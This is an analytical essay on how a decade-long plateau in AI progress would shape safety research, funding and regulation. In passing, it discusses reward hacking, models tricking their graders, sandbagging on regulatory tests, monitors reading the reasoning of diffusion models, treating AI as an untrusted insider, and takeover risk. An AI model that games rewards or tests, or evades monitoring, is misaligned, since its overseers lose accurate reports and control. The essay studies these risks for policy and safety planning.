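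Extra time might not produce a solution. Byrnes spent 2025 trying to work out how to align brain-like AI, and he reports in *My AGI safety research* that both of his candidate plans have severe problems that may be impossible to solve. One plan is to give the AI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law, but he worries that these desires would change as the AI learned new concepts. The other is to base the AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, on the instincts behind human compassion and respect for norms. Those instincts might only work in agents that think at human speed and live in a society where nobody is too powerful.

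Today's models could help with proofs, but a researcher first has to turn a vague question about safety into precise mathematics. Partial progress could still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could direct a later, more capable AI to continue an unfinished line of research, and that without such work to build on, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

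Training researchers also takes years, but the benefits compound because new researchers train others. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Dafoe was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, which has supplied many AI safety researchers and funders, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years.

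A plateau could easily stop that growth if investors cut funding for safety research, as they do in GO-Science's slow scenarios. Ord also warns that people who worry about AI may seem discredited if many years pass without the dramatic effects they spoke of. They can reduce this risk by giving a range of dates instead of a single year.

### Emergency measures

Some safety work makes sense mainly if AGI is close. Forethought's example is detailed plans that rely only on current techniques. If a plateau began in 2027, such a plan would probably name the wrong companies, models and politicians by 2036, because the field can change a lot in nine years. For example, large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

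Security measures would keep more of their value. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring. These precautions depend little on how the AI works, and during a plateau they would also reduce accidents with ordinary agents. They would be less useful if Byrnes is right that the next kind of AI will need very little computing power, because companies with strict security could not then keep it to themselves.

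### Would today's methods fit the AI that ends the plateau?

Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AI will resemble those of the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s more than those of language models. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which brain-like AI would not do. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough, such an AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly and would not care whether people lived or died. Forethought also suggests that AI trained on human text may be unusually safe, because it gains a deep understanding of human values before developers train it to act on them.

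He also expects very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of work, which could mean two years or much less. Researchers would therefore have to prepare while the approach still looked irrelevant. Tests before release would also be less informative, because an AI that keeps learning could lack a dangerous ability when tested and acquire it later.

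Byrnes thinks safety researchers should spread themselves across several kinds of algorithm, including language models, because nobody knows which kind will lead to AGI. He says brain-like AI currently gets far less attention than it should.

Studying today's models is useful because researchers can run experiments on them. Byrnes himself found neuroscience easier than alignment partly because it offers experimental evidence, while nobody can experiment on an AI that doesn't exist. Shah and colleagues argue that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous ability arises, so they leave the most speculative risks for later. Waiting depends on their assumption that abilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually.

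The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much warning researchers will get. If the new AI took five years to go from promising to dangerous, researchers who had spent the plateau studying language models could adapt their methods. If it took six months, they would have to rely mostly on what others had already prepared.

Shah and colleagues say that if a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would need to fundamentally rethink their approach. They are less worried about AI progress stalling, because the severe harms they plan for would then be less likely. If a plateau ended with a new kind of AI, they would have less to worry about during the plateau but would need to rethink their approach when it ended.

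### Which methods have carried over before

Interpretability researchers first traced circuits, small groups of connected units that do a particular job, in networks that recognise images. They later looked for circuits in transformers. The basic idea carried over, but researchers had to develop new techniques. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the methods designed for transformers do not apply directly to image networks.

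Some tools needed less change. Mamba and RWKV are language models that compress earlier text into an internal state, instead of looking back over the whole text as a transformer does. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced several findings about transformers in these models, including that researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a suitable pattern to its internal activity. It also introduced a version of this steering method that acts on the compressed state. It is still unclear how such a state stores information, or how to trace causes through its updates.

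*DLM-Scope* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it word by word. The researchers used the resulting features to steer the models and to track how the text developed.

Google DeepMind tested whether people can still follow a diffusion model's reasoning. An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises them all together. Between revisions, it also passes on lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of the longest chain of computation with no readable step. It seemed to be 28.6 times as long in DiffusionGemma as in Gemma 4, the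 ordinary model on which Google based it.

They then restricted the numbers to the model's most likely tokens at each position. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. The most likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, and if these guesses count as readable, the longest unreadable chain is only 1.1 times as long as in Gemma 4. Monitors that read the reasoning did about equally well on both models.

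This is encouraging, but Engels and colleagues warn that it depends on how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma. A large amount of reinforcement learning could make a later model much harder to read. It is also harder to reconstruct how DiffusionGemma reached an answer, because later words can influence earlier ones.

Knowledge of how AI goes wrong seems to last longer than the tools for detecting it. In the 2010s, researchers found that game-playing agents sometimes earned points by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Language models trained with reinforcement learning do the same, and this is now usually called reward hacking. But Engels and colleagues note that monitors can often detect it only in the model's written reasoning, which the older agents did not have.

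All the successful transfers of tools were between neural networks that learned from large collections of human data. A brain-like agent that never stops learning would be a much larger change, and none of these studies tested one. During a plateau, researchers could get better evidence by predicting which tools would fail on agents trained entirely through reinforcement learning, then testing them.

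### Dividing effort between short and long futures

Many safety researchers prefer to focus on futures in which AGI arrives soon. If it does, the work has to happen now, and few people will have had time to contribute, so each person's effort matters more. Researchers also know more about the AI of 2028 than about the AI of 2040. If AGI turns out to be far away, they can switch to slower projects later, and some of their urgent work will still be useful.

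The main reply is that some work cannot start late and catch up. A funder can double a project's budget in a year but cannot turn a new student into an experienced researcher that quickly. Ord thinks the AI safety community probably undervalues projects that take five years or more. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

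That answer depends heavily on the forecast. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right, even a one-year project has a substantial chance of finishing too late.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how the probability of a plateau affects the choice. Project A is worth 1 if there is no plateau and nothing if there is one. Project B is worth 3 if there is a plateau and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of a plateau, B has the higher expected value when

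$$3p>1-p$$

B is therefore the better choice once *p* exceeds 25%.

A research field can fund more than one project, and the first million dollars spent on a project usually achieves more than the tenth. The last column of the table assumes that each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount of value, which makes B's best share 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

| Probability of a plateau | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Best share of the budget for B |
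|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 56% |

The chance of a ten-year plateau starting now is at most 30%, so someone who had to choose one project should probably choose A. The field as a whole should still spend a substantial share of its resources on B. Theory and training deserve more than this, because they would also be useful if AI progressed slowly without reaching a plateau.

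Funders could also start with A and switch to B two years into a plateau, once it is clear that progress has stopped. If the delay reduces B's value by a fifth, starting with B is better only when *p* exceeds 62.5%. If it reduces B's value by half, the threshold is 40%. Waiting does little harm to work such as testing deployed models, but it does more harm to training researchers, since a field that grows by 25% a year would be 36% smaller at the end of the plateau if it started two years late.

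### What funders and researchers have proposed

Forethought gives different advice to researchers and funders who want to prevent an AI takeover. Two of its researchers compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition is less likely to leave a handful of people in control of the world. They therefore recommend focusing on the 2027 case only to people who could reduce takeover risk by at least 30–50% more in that case.

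Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, and new organisations need time to grow. The two researchers call their note rough and say that the future that looks best could easily change if they redid the estimates on another day. One reason they give for patience is that funders might later be able to hire human-level AI researchers for an extended period. A plateau of non-general AI would delay that opportunity until the plateau ended.

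*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models how quickly donors should spend their money. Even with an early date for AGI, the model's best spending rate is no more than 5% a year. The author says the model is wrong, so the figure is at most a weak reason for patience.

Some funders already support work on other kinds of AI. The Astera Institute, for example, has paid for Byrnes's research since 2022. But a plateau could leave many funders with less money for such work. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AGI comes soon, because of investments in AI companies, but notes that an AI winter could crash those companies' valuations. Funders who want to support ten years of research should therefore keep some of their money outside AI.

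## How a ten-year plateau would change the chances for regulation

A plateau would also give governments time, which they need because AI laws take years to write and can be out of date before they apply. But much of the pressure to pass these laws comes from fear of what AI will do next. If AI stopped improving, legislators might use the extra years to finish good rules, or they might turn to other subjects.

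### What governments could do with the time

The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that regulators face a "pacing problem", because technology changes faster than they can respond. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies the idea to European AI law. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the AI Act took over three years to pass after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to the policy researcher Anton Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, the Act's drafters first wrote rules for particular uses of AI. They then added rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds for training compute, shortly before developers began to rely more on inference compute.

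An amendment has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date is six years and eight months after the Commission's proposal. If the time horizon of frontier models doubled every seven months throughout that period, METR's older rate, it would grow about 2,800-fold before the duties applied. In a plateau, the law would still fit the systems its drafters had studied.

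Standards, audits and liability law would probably gain even more. Auditors have to learn which checks predict accidents, and courts build precedent one case at a time. Leicht points out that liability law works better for ordinary technology than for agents, because it is harder to decide who is responsible for what an agent does. If firms used much the same agents for ten years, judges would have time to settle when the developer is liable and when the user is.

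Treaties take even longer. The United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, countries began signing one in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. A treaty on that timetable would just fit into a ten-year plateau. By contrast, in November 2026 Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. At the present pace, the time horizon of frontier models would grow about tenfold before that deadline.

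Negotiators also need a way to check that everyone keeps their promises. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what kind of model a company is training inside. Chips that record how they are used might solve this problem, but they would take years to design and install. A plateau would provide that time, but governments might lack the will to use it. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that rival powers will cooperate only after serious incidents, and governments that no longer feared the next model could let the talks drag on.

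### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A plateau would help with the lack of knowledge, because regulators could watch the same abilities at work in thousands of hospitals, schools and firms, and compare places with different rules. But entrenchment would get worse because adoption would continue. In the earlier illustration, where AI stops improving now, the share of American firms using AI more than doubles by 2031. A law that took effect that year would have to change how more than twice as many firms work as a law that took effect now.

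The best time to write rules for existing AI would be the first few years of a plateau, because evidence would be accumulating quickly and many firms would not yet have organised their work around the technology. A government can tighten standards for medical AI step by step, as it might for cars, but decisions about open-weight models are harder to postpone because it cannot recall a model after release.

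The dilemma would begin again when a new kind of AI ended the plateau. Nobody would depend on the new systems yet, but their effects would also be unknown. Leicht worries that this early stage could be very short.

### Leicht's case that a plateau closes the window

*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) considers plateaus that begin because investors lose patience or current methods stop working. Leicht expects any such plateau to be temporary, and argues that it would make politicians less cautious just when they should be preparing.

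With few new abilities or kinds of harm in the news, politicians would feel less need to act. AI companies would also press them to weaken existing rules, arguing that this would help restart progress. People who had warned of fast-growing risks would seem to have been wrong, so politicians might distrust their next warning even if the evidence for it was much better.

Meanwhile, two kinds of overhang would build up. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and the supply of energy and skilled workers might keep growing because other industries need them too. A new method could then use all of these resources at once. Leicht asks readers to imagine that developers had invented today's language models when computing was 100 times as cost-efficient. They could have scaled the models up much faster, leaving legislators much less time to respond.

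Adoption would create the other overhang. ChatGPT's early faults did little damage because few people relied on it or gave it important data. After a long plateau, AI would already be part of office software, customer service and government, and people would be used to trusting it. Companies could put a new kind of model into those systems almost immediately, so its early faults would affect far more people. The new model might also fail in unfamiliar ways that the old safeguards did not cover.

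The size of the computing overhang depends on why progress stopped. If chips delivered 40% more computing power per dollar each year, a dollar would buy 29 times as much after ten years. Leicht's hundredfold improvement would need annual gains of 58%. An investment crash could slow these gains, since chipmakers would cancel new factories. A new method might also run badly on chips designed for language models. The adoption overhang is more certain, because firms would keep adopting AI during almost any plateau.

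People who oppose a deliberate pause in AI development make a similar argument. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* claims that a pause would make it more likely that one AI, or a handful, suddenly became far more capable. Leicht also opposes a pause. According to the critical reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one of his reasons is that there is little compute overhang today. But a pause would probably create a more dangerous overhang than a plateau, because developers would already know how to use the extra chips. After a plateau, they would first have to find a method that worked.

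### What happened when AI seemed to slow down

AI safety policy was in retreat in late 2024, when many people thought AI progress was stalling, but the apparent slowdown explains little of the retreat. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, lists the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most powerful models, and the threat to President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, before most of the reports that scaling was failing, and AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how hard large parts of the technology industry fought the bill. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, after winning the November election.

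Leicht's account does support his point about credibility. Some decision-makers saw AI-assisted biological weapons as a much more urgent danger than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that existing models posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had stressed this danger lost credibility. This happened without a plateau, simply because the warnings had run ahead of the technology.

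The disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a better test. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in Transformer, reports that many people took it as a sign that AI was approaching its limits, although the model was exactly on METR's trend. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI" and called predictions of huge job losses overhyped. The article warns that officials like Sacks could gain a false sense of security.

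Lawmakers nevertheless kept passing AI laws. Less than two months after GPT-5's launch, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with a weakened version of its RAISE Act. Sacks and his allies tried to override such state laws, but they had started before GPT-5 came out. In July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state regulation. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

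In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) now attributes the timing of AI laws mainly to elections and public attention. He predicted a short window for a federal law in early 2027, after the midterm elections and before presidential campaigning began. He also expected public attention to keep growing because older models were reaching ordinary users, who used them in both impressive and harmful ways.

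That explanation weakens his argument from 2024. Older models would still reach new users during a plateau, so voters would keep demanding action on child safety, fraud and jobs. Complacency would be a bigger problem for laws about future models, which protect people from harms they have not yet seen. A plateau might therefore bring more AI regulation overall but less preparation for whatever came next.

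Neither episode was a real plateau or lasted more than a few months, so we cannot infer from them how politicians would behave after five years of little progress. Governments can also retreat from regulation for reasons other than slow progress, since the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while AI was improving rapidly.

### Rules aimed at the frontier

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates two aims that governments often confuse. She argues that they can realistically track the most advanced models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. It is much harder to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, out of the wrong hands, because that ability gets cheaper every year.

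Compute thresholds, which apply rules to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, suit the first aim. They need regular updates while AI is improving, and Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have classified poorly the models released within a year. In a strict plateau they would work worse, because more efficient training would gradually bring equally capable models under the limit. They would still reveal an attempt to restart progress with a much larger training run, but would miss a new kind of AI that needed little compute.

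Licensing would let a government decide which models a company may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that licensing would have to cover open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. Nuclear controls work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no such physical bottleneck. They also think licensing punishes toolmakers for what criminals might do. They note that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

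Kapoor and Narayanan expect these restrictions to delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. Other estimates put open-weight models as much as 18 months behind the best closed models, which would give defenders useful time. Defenders get this time with each new ability while AI is improving, but in a plateau they would get it only once. Licences for new models would do little after comparable models were freely available.

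### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Toner prefers to use the delay to prepare. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or by modestly delaying their spread. During the buffer, power companies could rebuild their cybersecurity, suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and health services could stockpile protective equipment.

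Toner warns that these buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly. A simple calculation shows why. If each new danger takes *A* months to prepare for and a new one appears every *m* months, the number of defensive projects under way at once is about

$$N=\frac{A}{m}$$

Suppose each project to build defences against a new danger takes three years. If one danger appears every year, governments have to run three projects at a time, and if one appears every four months, they have to run nine. If each buffer lasts only a year, society is also exposed to every danger for two years before its defences are ready. In a plateau, no new projects would begin, and the last would finish within three years if governments kept paying for the existing ones. Society would be just as exposed at first, but only until those projects finished.

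Kapoor and Narayanan call for much the same measures under the name of resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that automatic tools anyone can download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended and need help now.

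Governments have neglected this work because it requires many organisations to act together. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to share information, and thousands of hospitals and water companies have to change what they do. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier. A plateau would leave more time for coordination, though it might remove the urgency that gets budgets approved.

These measures reduce the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of diffusion, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes it. During a plateau the ability would stay fixed but keep spreading, so adaptation would become the main task. Toner does not expect adaptation to work against an AI that tries to take control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

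### Expertise inside government

Leicht proposes giving governments the staff and tools to follow AI through booms and slumps. He considers the AI safety institutes founded since 2023 the best result of the first wave of AI policy, because they gained respect without provoking much opposition. Politics can still affect them, though. In June 2025 the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission.

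Outside advice is a poor substitute for such staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* notes that a Dutch advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that did not mention large language models, and released it three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Britain's institute recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, while the EU's AI Office hired mostly junior staff because of salary limits and slow procedures.

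*AI Preparedness* recommends 20 policies for Europe that its authors expect to work in five futures, including a plateau. They rate expertise in government as critical in nearly all of these futures and still valuable in a plateau. They consider research on making open-weight models harder to misuse critical in a plateau, when such models would be widespread, but warn that it may never fully succeed. These ratings are the judgments of a small group that chose the policies it thought most robust from over 40 ideas, so they are not evidence that the policies work.

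| Policy | In a ten-year plateau | While AI improves quickly | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Miss cheaper models of equal ability | Cover most frontier models if regularly updated | Bet on fast progress |
| Licences to release models | Achieve little once open-weight models catch up | Can give defenders some months | Bet on fast progress |
| Detailed rules for particular uses | Have time to mature | May be out of date when they apply | Bet on a plateau |
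| Incident reporting | Builds up accident statistics on stable systems | Gives early warning of new behaviour | Useful in both |
| Defence of hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Can catch up with known threats | Reduces harm but may fall behind | Useful in both |
| Expertise in government | Enforces rules and watches for new methods | Assesses new models quickly | Useful in both, if its budget survives |

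A government that is unsure which future to expect should start with the last three policies. It could still pass detailed rules for medicine or hiring, as long as an agency can revise them without a new law.

### One plateau with two endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, also describes a plateau year by year. In its main scenario, developers run out of good data by 2026, and models trained by reinforcement learning learn to trick the software that grades them. American investment dries up, Europe catches up with the help of open-weight models, and progress has largely stopped by late 2026. Progress actually sped up in 2026, so the dates are wrong, but the scenario can still show how policies might work in a later plateau.

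Early in 2027 the scenario's leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times as much compute as any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the result is only slightly better than before. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep using AI. Doctors learn to check its advice, and large companies and essential services install good defences against a growing number of cyberattacks. International rules make it harder to obtain materials for a biological weapon. By 2029 most people see AI as an ordinary tool.

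In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Policymakers treat it as an isolated success, and four months later another company releases an open-weight model that is almost as good. The model includes safeguards meant to survive retraining, but a research group removes them by December 2027. Criminals then attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but people have already copied the dangerous ones.

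The second ending closely follows Leicht's argument. Officials are complacent, AI is already widely used, and the next advance spreads before anyone prepares. The new law would also work poorly in the long term, because if the number of operations needed halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations when the ban passed would fall below the limit in a little over two years.

The two endings differ only in whether a training run succeeds, and governments could not have known the result in advance. The adaptation buffer in the second ending lasts about half a year, far too short to secure thousands of small firms and town halls, so governments would have had to start during the plateau, when the work seemed least urgent. That work would also have helped in the first ending, where cybercrime rises anyway. Banning open-weight models during the plateau could have prevented the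 worst attacks in the second ending, but in the first it would have removed the cheap, widely available tools behind the winter's benefits.

### Signals that should change policy

Governments need to notice when a plateau begins or ends, and direct tests of models and reports of incidents are better guides than chip installations or economic data. Leicht notes that nobody could have foreseen reasoning models by watching where companies installed their chips, because the same chips serve many purposes. Figures on jobs and growth arrive too late.

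| Signal | Likely meaning | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|
| For a year, no company's models improve on a fixed set of hard tasks | A plateau may have begun | Write detailed standards and liability rules, and protect the budget for monitoring |
| An open-weight model matches the best closed ones on private tests | The buffer for existing dangers has run out | Stop relying on release controls for those dangers and spend more on defence |
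| Serious accidents increase while test scores stay flat | Firms are giving agents too much access | Restrict what agents may do in critical systems |
| A new kind of AI handles unfamiliar tasks at the first attempt, or matches the leaders with far less compute | The plateau may be ending | Test it before release, delay open publication and revise the thresholds |
| A company's internal models pull far ahead of its public ones | Public tests no longer show the frontier | Give government experts access to the internal models |

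A legislature could write a law with rules that apply only once AI passes a certain test. Leicht doubts that this would work, because developers could deliberately train a model to pass or fail the test, and politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. A plateau would give researchers time to improve the tests but would make the political problem worse. It would probably be easier to let an existing agency act on test results, while requiring it to publish its reasons and having the legislature regularly review its use of that power.

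The agency should require less evidence to act on the end of a plateau than on the start of one. A false alarm about a new model might delay one product by a few months, but if the agency missed a real advance, anyone could download the model before the agency had tested it.
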